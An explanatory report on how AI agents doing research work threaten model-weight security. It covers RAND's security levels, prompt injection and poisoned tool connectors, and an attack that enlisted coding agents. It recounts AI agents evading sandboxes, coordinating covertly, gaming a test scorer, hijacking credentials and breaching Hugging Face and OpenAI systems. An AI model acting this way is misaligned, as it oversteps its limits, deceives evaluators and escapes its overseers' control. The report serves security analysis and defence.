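# How automating AI research and infrastructure changes security risks to model weights

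## How model weights are protected, and what that protection assumes

A trained AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it behaves. Training adjusts them gradually until the model does well on its training data. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable computers can run the model. Weight security is the part of information security that tries to prevent unauthorised copying. It matters most for frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

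Companies designed their protections for model weights when people wrote the code, ran the machines and approved access. AI agents, AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line or a work account, now do part of that work. They also take part in automated AI research, designing, running and analysing experiments to improve AI models. How well the protections still work depends on what their designers assumed.

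### What a thief gets

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Storing each weight in half a byte shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes, which lowers quality somewhat but leaves a usable model. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 is terabytes in size and expect later models to be larger.

Those terabytes hold the result of nearly all the expensive work on the model. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words) at the prices of the time. At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than fifteen trillion tokens. Besides the file, a thief needs only computers to run it on and knowledge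 of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

The loss is also permanent. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can monitor what customers ask, refuse some requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this once the weights are on someone else's machine. Whoever holds the file can copy it again, pass it on and remove the developer's safety training. The owner may not notice the theft, because copying leaves the original intact. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites are about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

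A company has to guard many copies of a model's weights. During training it saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Long-term storage holds more copies, and so does every group of servers that answers users' questions (inference). RAND distinguishes five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Researchers may also copy weights to a separate server for convenience and leave them there. According to *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights (Thiergart, 2025), some AI companies' weights were still on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, as late as May 2025. If one forgotten copy is poorly protected, an attacker can steal the weights from there, however well the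 company protects the other copies.

### How RAND grades attackers and defences

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, 18 of whom worked or had worked at frontier AI organisations. The rest came from government, the security industry and the study of insider threats. From these interviews and the published record they compiled 38 ways of getting at weights, which they call attack vectors, and sorted them into nine categories:

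- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials (a credential is a password, key or token that lets a person or program into a system)
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing that system, for instance through a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as text that makes a model execute code
- getting data out of isolated systems, for instance by reading their electromagnetic emissions
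- physical break-ins
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planting a candidate in a job

Most of the attack vectors have been used successfully in the real world. The list also includes a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence, and some AI-specific ones that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely.

*Securing AI Model Weights* then assesses how feasible each attack vector is for five classes of attacker. These operational capacity (OC) classes, OC1 to OC5, are defined by an operation's people, time, money and prior access. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the classes. A system at SL3, for example, can likely stop attackers up to OC3.

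| Classes | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional hackers on opportunistic or low-priority attacks | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3, SL3 | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
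| OC4, SL4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies on standard operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5, SL5 | The most capable states on their few top priorities | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets understate the resources of attackers at the top of the scale. An OC5 operation also draws on infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades, on legal cover, and on the power to intercept communications. A state that already has a stock of undisclosed software flaws spends very little to use them again.

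Each protective measure is introduced at the lowest security level whose attackers could carry out the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them. The feasibility scores used to make these assignments run from 1 to 5 and are meant to show the centre of gravity of expert opinion rather than a true average. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed about stronger ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is therefore most reliable at its lower levels, and a claim that a company has reached SL4 is more open to dispute than a claim that it has reached SL2.

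### What the higher levels require

Up to SL2, a company mostly applies ordinary security measures thoroughly. It keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, encrypts them, logs every access and requires staff to sign in with hardware keys.

SL3 adds protection against insiders. An insider is anyone or anything with authorised access that causes harm through it, on purpose or not, and RAND's examples are employees. The company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and even authorised users can no longer read them directly. They work through interfaces that make copying hard, and RAND suggests three designs. The company can expose only functions that its security team has vetted, such as text in and text out. It can let researchers run any code they like on a server but cap the output, for example at 400 kilobytes an hour. Or it can let them work freely in a room where the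 machines have no outside connection and no storage device may enter or leave. Many existing research workflows fit none of these designs, because popular software for debugging a model or studying its internals needs full access to the weights.

At most 100 people may run arbitrary code under the output cap, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Every update to sensitive code needs dual authorisation, meaning approval from two authorised people, and a full copy of the weights needs several approvers, including a senior executive. All employees undergo background checks, and those with access to weights or sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. The company also tells staff that it monitors their interactions with the weights and will prosecute tampering.

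SL4 assumes an attacker who has many undisclosed software flaws to exploit, so the designers stop trusting software at the critical points. The weights move to an isolated part of the network, in effect a weight enclave, that runs only approved, signed code. Hardware, such as a low-bandwidth cable, enforces an outbound data limit, a hard cap on how fast data can leave the enclave. RAND suggests a limit of about 5 percent of the weights' size per year across all connections, or 100 gigabytes a year for a two-terabyte model, but adds that the right threshold needs more research. Changes to the code around the weights wait at least 24 hours so that several people can see them and object. The experts agreed overwhelmingly on the value of confidential computing, in which only a sealed part of the processor can decrypt the weights, and it releases only the model's answers. In 2024 the versions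 available for AI chips did not yet withstand physical attack.

SL5 requires the strictest isolation. Outside production use, the weights stay on a network with no external connection, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave it per month by any route. For production, RAND proposes new devices that would store the weights and run the model but be unable to output the weights. Nobody may work unsupervised. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail, while SL4 requires four and SL5 eight. Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

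### The level that companies have reached

No leading company states its level publicly. The best public estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart, co-lead of the SL5 Task Force. In May 2025 Thiergart judged that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that perhaps a few of the most advanced had begun on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. The task force is a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American AI companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives a similar range of SL2 to SL3.

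This evidence is weak. The figure is Thiergart's own estimate and is well over a year old, and no auditor could confirm the levels, because RAND explicitly offers its benchmarks as guidance and not as a standard. But she works with the companies concerned, and nothing more systematic is public.

If she was right, the omission of insiders from the SL2 threat model matters for everything that follows. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Most leading companies were then, in mid-2025, still building their first systematic defences against insiders, and their blueprint was for human staff.

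### Eight assumptions

The measures above make sense only if certain assumptions about companies, attackers and weights hold. The list of assumptions below is this report's own, and RAND does not present it in this form.

1. Only a few known accounts can reach the weights.
2. Insiders are people, who can be vetted and deterred.
3. Fewer people with access means less insider risk.
4. A competent person understands each change and approval.
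5. Weights are far larger than the data that legitimately leaves.
6. Weights must be online to earn money, so they cannot be isolated.
7. An attacker is limited by skilled human labour.
8. Theft of the weights is the loss to prevent.

Assumptions 5 to 8 are close to the text of RAND's report, though it doesn't always state them as strongly. The report lists size as one of its two technical assumptions. It says that frontier models are large and growing, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. That covers half of number 5. The other half, that legitimate traffic is small by comparison, comes up with the outbound data limits, on which the experts disagreed. Some thought a company could impose such limits without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought the limits would do severe harm and would not work anyway. The report adds that capping outbound data might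 no longer be tenable if much smaller models became dangerous to spread.

The other technical assumption is that customers can reach these models online at all hours, which limits how far a company can isolate them. In practice, companies tend to isolate training and research and make an exception for the public service. RAND's proposed devices for SL5 are meant to get around this exception. A later RAND design, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, has the same aim. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that serve a model through one-way data links, with limited connectivity and fixed software. It is unclear whether a company could sell such a service at scale, and Thiergart lists whether inference can continue at SL5 at all among the unsolved problems.

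The attacker scale illustrates number 7 because it measures attackers partly by how many skilled people they have and how long those people work. A company needs different measures against ten professionals working for several months than against a hundred working for a year. The scale also includes prior access and infrastructure, so labour was never the only limit. Nevo and colleagues note that the labour needed was already changing in one area, because language models were automating spearphishing, the writing of deceptive messages tailored to one victim. Their feasibility scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and they warn that some of the scores might change substantially over time.

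Number 8 is a decision about scope. RAND covers only theft, copying and mimicry of the weights, and leaves out tampering with a model, misuse of legitimate access, and the confidentiality of source code and architecture. It focuses on weights because they combine the results of all the costly inputs and are easier to guard than an architecture, which an engineer can memorize. RAND acknowledges that the omitted matters are important. A company's security level therefore doesn't measure its security in general. A company could meet every weight measure at SL4 and still lose its algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later set out a separate scale for protecting those insights.

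The first four are harder to pin down because they have to be inferred from the measures. Number 1 is easy to infer. Caps of 100, 50 and 20 people would be pointless if the company did not know who could reach the weights, and at SL3 no one keeps standing access and permissions lapse unless someone renews them. But the definition of a sensitive interaction includes interacting with any code that can access the weights and any configuration file that affects their security, so many more accounts matter than just those that can open the file. RAND knew that programs hold credentials, since at SL2 it tells security teams to track the access of devices, services and processes as well as individuals, but it applied its numerical caps to people.

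The third assumption is nearly explicit. RAND calls reducing the number of people with access a critical part of dealing with insiders and lists it among its urgent recommendations. The experts disagreed about how far to go. Some wanted access limited to the low tens of people, while others said such a cut was unnecessary or infeasible. RAND suggested that tighter interfaces could ease the trade-off. Neither group needed to consider how much one authorised person could do in a day.

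RAND's measures specific to insiders assume that the insider is human. Background checks require a past to investigate. Warnings about prosecution, integrity tests at SL4 and reports from colleagues about changes in someone's behaviour all assume an employee who has something to lose and whose usual behaviour others know. When RAND says that staff should know about the monitoring, to deter those who are "nonaligned", it means employees. It never claims that only a person could be an insider, and its measures for containing whoever is inside would work on anything. For example, an output cap limits a human and an AI alike. One SL4 test places software inside the protected system that tries to replicate itself and contact the internet, to check that the isolation holds. By 2025 Thiergart was telling policymakers to treat AI models as a new type of insider threat.

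RAND's measures only partly imply number 4. Dual authorisation forces an attacker who has taken over one account to take over another, which works even if both approvers click without reading. It also gives a second person the chance to notice that a change is harmful, which works only if that person understands the change. The 24-hour wait at SL4 illustrates both functions. RAND justifies it by the case of an attacker who controls several employees' devices and could otherwise propose and approve a malicious change overnight. The wait gives other people time to see the change and block it if it looks malicious. RAND specifies how many people must approve a change and how long they must have, but not how much of the change they must be able to follow, presumably because this didn't need specifying in a company where engineers wrote the code by hand and other engineers reviewed it.

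## What AI agents can reach inside an AI company

RAND's caps limit how many people can access model weights, and a company can enforce them only if it knows which accounts can reach the weights. Keeping a list of those accounts was feasible when each one belonged to an employee or to a program with one fixed job. An AI agent also needs its own account or uses an existing one, and its activity changes from task to task. Whether the list can stay short and accurate depends on how much work agents do and which permissions that work requires.

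### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80 percent figure covers production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remaining code includes automatically generated files that no human wrote. The company's leaders have also estimated the share at 90 percent or more, counting scripts and experimental code. An earlier 90 percent claim led to a dispute over definitions in 2025, when *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, cast doubt on it.

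Figures from larger companies are lower but older. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's chief executive put the share at his company at about 30 percent in April 2025.

Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also built an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that a person set the task in broad terms and supervised while the AI did most of it. More than 90 percent of the work was at least at the level below, where the AI does large chunks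 under close direction, and none was fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic derived the index from internal work records such as Slack messages.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) uses the term for a system that people direct and that can handle clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI bases the claim on its own measurements. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, whereas before June the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. However, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

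No outsider has verified these numbers, and the companies have an interest in overstating them to appear advanced and in understating agents' autonomy to appear in control. The evidence behind such judgements can also be thin. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that an earlier Anthropic judgement about automation rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. But even if the true shares were half as large, agents would be doing a lot of the work that used to require an employee's account.

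In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform for research and engineering. Most of them presumably can't reach the model weights, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many of its agents can.

### From training run to release

The stages of a model's development suggest some of what agents can reach. OpenAI sorts its agents' work using another Epoch AI scheme, which divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

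High-level planning makes up a very small fraction of the text that OpenAI's coding agents produce. In January 2026, most of their work was writing code for research and infrastructure. To do this, an agent needs to read and change files in the company's code repository and run tests on a few machines. It doesn't need the weights, which don't exist yet. But the training program will create the weights and save them to storage, so an agent can write the code that handles the weights without ever opening a weight file.

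Someone has to monitor a training run for weeks or months, and OpenAI reports a notable increase in the use of agents for this. Monitoring requires access only to logs and measurements. Restarting a crashed run requires launching a job that loads the latest checkpoint, so whoever launches it controls a program that can read the weights.

An agent's access can also expand quickly during an outage. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text for context and access to the cluster, the linked machines running the jobs. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. Saving that much time gives engineers a strong reason to grant broad access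 first and consider narrower permissions later.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, trains the model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Many of the tasks involve writing and running code, so the model being trained is itself an agent. Its weights are on one set of servers, and its code runs in containers (a common kind of confined environment) that the company has to connect to those servers. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. While investigating how its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it had discovered that agents had compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure. It restored the service with significant additional restrictions.

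Testing the finished model mostly involves sending it questions, though the versions tested often lack the public model's safeguards. Research on the model's internals usually requires access to the weights.

To release a model, engineers copy its weights to the servers that will answer customers, and they maintain the surrounding software. Agents also work at this stage. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models. Claude also reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged.

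Some models are never released publicly. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a model that Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 and intends only for internal use. The company still has to run such a model for its staff and their agents. An attacker who wants the best weights would therefore target the internal service, which is also where agents are most numerous.

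### Querying, running code and administering

These tasks give agents three kinds of access, which differ greatly in how close they bring an attacker to the weights.

Most agents only need to query a model, which means sending it text and receiving text back. The weights stay on a server that the agents can't log in to. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Nobody took any weights. An attacker with query access can still use a model's answers to train an imitation, which is a different and usually weaker model.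 Anthropic treats about 10,000 or more transcripts as enough to matter if the imitation improves on tasks the company considers high-risk.

Other agents run code on machines that hold the weights, for example to study a model's internals or to debug training. RAND's cap of 100 people was meant to limit this kind of access. If the code can read the weights in memory or on disk, the remaining obstacle to theft is getting several hundred gigabytes or more out of the network without being stopped. An agent that starts ten sub-agents on such a machine adds ten actors with access, but the number of people counted under the cap stays the same.

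The last group administers storage, job scheduling or deployment, or responds to outages. An administrator who never opens a weight file can often still get at it by copying the disk that holds it, starting a job with permission to read it or changing who has permission. RAND anticipated this when it counted changes to security-related configuration files as sensitive interactions. An agent that runs jobs can easily end up administering them too. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's summary of the company's report, says that an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

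Anthropic found out from the deletions, because it wasn't logging this employee's use of AI. It believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since introduced controls that would very likely have prevented the agent from skipping the permission checks. The "very sensitive resources" may not have included weights, and nothing suggests that anyone tried to copy any. Still, for a time, agents that Anthropic didn't know about were acting on one of its more sensitive clusters, and checking the list of authorised employees would not have revealed them.

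### New routes to the weights

Agents also give outsiders new ways in. The best known is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. This works because the user's request, the files the agent opens and the output of its commands all reach the language model as text, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions to follow. An attacker can put the text in a code comment, a document or the description of a software package. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because the agent is already inside the network with its user's permissions.

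A planted document that an agent finds during a routine web search can corrupt the agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which reviews 116 papers. One method in the survey, MINJA, planted entries in agents' memories through ordinary queries alone, with a success rate of 98.2 percent. These are research results, and a laboratory set-up can be easier to attack than a company's own systems.

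There is also some evidence that prompt injection is harder in practice than the papers suggest. Anthropic argues that anyone who could reliably hijack agents would have a financial incentive to do so, because they would get free computing, and that nobody is known to have managed this on a significant scale. This argument is reasonable for mass hijacking but applies less to weight theft, where an attacker can study one company for months and needs to succeed only once. Anthropic itself writes in an engineering post that defences inside the model will never be 100 percent effective and need other protections around them.

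A successful injection is more useful to an attacker when the agent has borrowed credentials. The simplest way to set up an agent is to let it act through its user's login, which gives it access to everything the user can reach, including systems unrelated to the task. The logs then record the agent's actions as the employee's. An agent may also acquire credentials on its own initiative to finish a task. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's finding of "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by its model Opus 4.6 during internal pilot use. An authentication token proves that a user has already signed in, so whoever holds it can act as that user.

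The alternative is to give every agent or job its own account, which expires when the work is done. This is better practice, because a stolen credential soon stops working and the logs show whether the agent or the person acted. But with 30,000 agents running at once, many of them starting sub-agents, a company could create and discard more accounts in a day than its security team could review. The team has to check the rules for issuing accounts instead. If one rule is too generous, every account created under it gets the same excess permission, and the accounts may no longer exist by the time someone investigates.

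Agents reach other systems through tool connectors, small programs that link them to a code repository, a database or a chat service. Many connectors follow a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Each one comes with a text description of what the tool does, which the agent reads. Chu describes malicious connectors that hide instructions in this description and make the agent send out sensitive data, while looking to the agent like legitimate tools. Checking a connector for malware is not enough to make it safe. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check but still loads a poisoned documentation file into the agent's context.

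Agents also write much of the code that controls access, and that code may contain flaws. Many Anthropic employees thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. But the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the rate of flaws per line stayed the same, an attacker would have eight times as many flaws to find. The real increase is probably smaller, because much of the extra code has nothing to do with security. Agents can also reduce the number of flaws that reach production. Anthropic found that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public chat service.

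### Attacks through the tools themselves

An attacker can also tamper with outside software that a company's engineers or agents install, in what is called a supply-chain attack. In August 2025 attackers published altered versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript software, in the public registry where developers download such packages. Installing one ran a hidden script that collected GitHub and package-registry tokens, keys for logging in to remote machines, and data from cryptocurrency wallets. The script also looked for AI coding agents on the machine and instructed them to search it for files worth stealing. It then posted the stolen data to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. The attackers later used stolen tokens to make private repositories public.

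The script looked for credentials, not weights, which would have been far too large to post this way. Stolen credentials are still among the most direct routes to weights in RAND's list, and a developer at an AI company may have credentials that lead to a training cluster. The attack was also new because the thieves didn't need to program a thorough search of each victim's files. They could write a request in English and let a tool the victim had installed and authorised do the search.

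In July 2026, an AI agent attempted a supply-chain attack while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing several models with reduced safeguards and live internet access. According to rud.is, the agent offered an open-source project a real bug fix with a malicious installer hidden inside, then used a second account to make it look as if someone had approved the change. The agent had picked the wrong target, and the attack failed. Malicious code hidden in a working bug fix is a particular problem for companies whose agents choose and install open-source packages by themselves.

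### A repository too large to search

Until recently, a company's size and untidiness gave it some protection. An intruder who got hold of an employee's account still had to find out what was valuable, where it was and how the systems fitted together. This might take weeks of reading before the intruder could do anything useful.

OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, five people familiar with the company's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The monorepo was dense and complicated, and OpenAI relied on that to some extent, intentionally or not. The complexity may have deterred some attackers in the past, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. Researchers at the security company Hacktron AI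 said they reached the monorepo in July 2026 after breaking into employees' ChatGPT accounts.

OpenAI disputes that this puts its most valuable assets within reach. It says the monorepo does not contain all of its code or critical details of its models, including the weights, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. Its statement is plausible, because weights are far too large to store conveniently with source code. The people who described the problem are anonymous, and some of the practices they describe have ended.

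Even if OpenAI is right, the repository matters for the security of the weights. Source code can show which services load a model, where checkpoints go, which accounts have permission and which part of the system nobody has looked at for a year. An attacker with this information can skip the slow work of learning how the system is laid out. The people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the confined environments in which researchers test models, and that employees often modified these tools without anyone checking the changes. OpenAI says that it now reviews them regularly. Such weaknesses were harder to exploit when attackers had to find them by reading a very large body of code by hand.

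AI assistants also make internal documents easier to find. Prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The charge is unproven, and the documents were not about weights. But an assistant that searches everything its user may open lets that person learn much more about the company than the people who set the old permissions had in mind. Many of those permissions were broad because almost nobody would have used them in full.

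### Listing permissions as well as people

A company can no longer rely on a list of authorised employees, but it can still keep the number of routes to the weights small. To do this, it has to list every account, human or not, that can read or copy the weights, change who may do so, or change code that runs with such access. The last group is the hardest to keep small because it may include any agent that edits infrastructure code. To shorten the list, the company would have to separate the code that runs with access to the weights from the rest of its code.

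Each agent would also need its own identity, with fewer permissions than its user has. Anthropic's engineers note that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live systems. Read-only access prevents sabotage but not theft, so to protect weights the company would have to limit most agents to querying the model.

Some existing controls apply no matter who is using the system. Those Anthropic lists for its weights include two-person approval for access, limits on outgoing data, a rule that only approved programs may run, and hourly sign-in renewal for privileged cloud accounts. An agent that has taken over an employee's login would still face all of these. Outsiders can't easily judge how well they work, because the company's public risk report lists ten controls but the caveats on six are blacked out, with no indication of which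 six.

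## When the insider is an AI agent

RAND's output caps and isolated networks would contain an AI agent as well as an employee. It is less clear that screening and the threat of prosecution would have any effect on an agent with an employee's access. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some evidence on this.

### Does an agent count as an insider?

US agencies use a definition of insider risk that a national task force set out in 2012. An insider has authorised access and uses it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that AI models already meet both conditions. Three of the four work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour. Because unwitting harm counts, the definition can apply whether or not a model has intentions. Authorised access can also include a special understanding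 of an organisation, which an agent that searches internal documents is likely to acquire.

Pistillo and colleagues' evidence of harm comes mostly from experiments, in which models have blackmailed their developers, sabotaged tasks, covertly tried to use forbidden tools and lied to the people overseeing them. They acknowledge that models may not behave this way in ordinary use. Most insider programmes define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so an agency can vet and monitor every employee and still have no equivalent procedure for the models those employees use.

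The argument from the definition is hard to fault, but the gap in coverage is narrower at AI companies because the memorandum is about US agencies and their contractors. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already requires the companies that sign it to guard against models that copy themselves out of their developers' systems or commit sabotage, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026).

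Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they also call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. Delaney and colleagues treat the two as separate threats. They assess both by means, motive and opportunity, but use different evidence of motive. For employees they would report on security vetting and past violations, and for models on tests that tempt the model to misbehave, records of cheating during training, and research on the model's internals. What happened at OpenAI suggests the differences go well beyond motive.

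### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the most the models could do. About 95 percent of the agents later involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

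Each agent worked in a confined environment without direct internet access and, supposedly, without contact with other agents. To install software, it could reach one internal server that fetched and stored public packages. All the agents shared this server, which was connected to the internet.

The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on the package server on 12 May, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access around that time, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the notes or see their significance.

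On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also wiped the notes, and resumed its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found other flaws, regained internet access and started a new message board.

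Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them found the board. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Many of these agents had tasks in which nobody could have retrieved the flag through the intended weakness. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours the agents worked out how to compute the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper describing the test, and they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version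 had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected. One agent with a large remaining budget assigned work to hundreds of others. Agents close to the end of their budgets took on experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information.

This search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the public internet, and posted them on the board. The next day agents got Hugging Face's servers to run their commands, and about 700 agents joined the attack. In under 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories.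 Early on 12 July many agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July some agents, running on a different internal model, regained control of the package server using keys and code that earlier agents had left there. The same day, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials used by OpenAI's security monitoring.

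Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's staff to the agents. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials. This was nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers.

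OpenAI now requires high-risk code in such tests to run in more strongly isolated virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls, and bars it from reaching the internet even through another service. The company has also extended its monitoring of chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before acting, from internal coding to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious event, and they should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a problem within another 30. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, although it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

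### Whether the weights were in reach

OpenAI's technical report describes no agent reading, copying or looking for model weights. It mentions weights only when describing the company's response. By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model's family. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also promises tighter control over access to weights in general. METR's investigators had no mandate to examine the compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

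There is thus no evidence of theft, but it is unclear whether the agents could have reached the weights. The cluster they took over supported the confined environments where agents run code, and a model's weights normally sit on other servers. But the 956 secrets gave access to several systems, the agents obtained tokens for the service that manages cloud permissions, and research storage locations evidently held copies of checkpoints. OpenAI has not said publicly whether any of the secrets gave access to those locations.

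The size of the weights would have been another obstacle. The largest file whose size OpenAI reports is a 731-megabyte private dataset, which agents brought into OpenAI's environment from outside. A 500-gigabyte model is almost 700 times larger, and agents would have had to move it out.

### How an agent differs from an employee

A company can vet a model more thoroughly than a person. It can put the model in thousands of staged situations, give it chances to misbehave and read its reasoning each time, but the results apply only to the version and set-up it tested. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. Unlike an employee who changes teams, a model given different instructions may need vetting again. Companies may also test a research prototype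 less than a product. Only when OpenAI reviewed its records did it learn that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. It now plans to test the behaviour of models it doesn't release, too.

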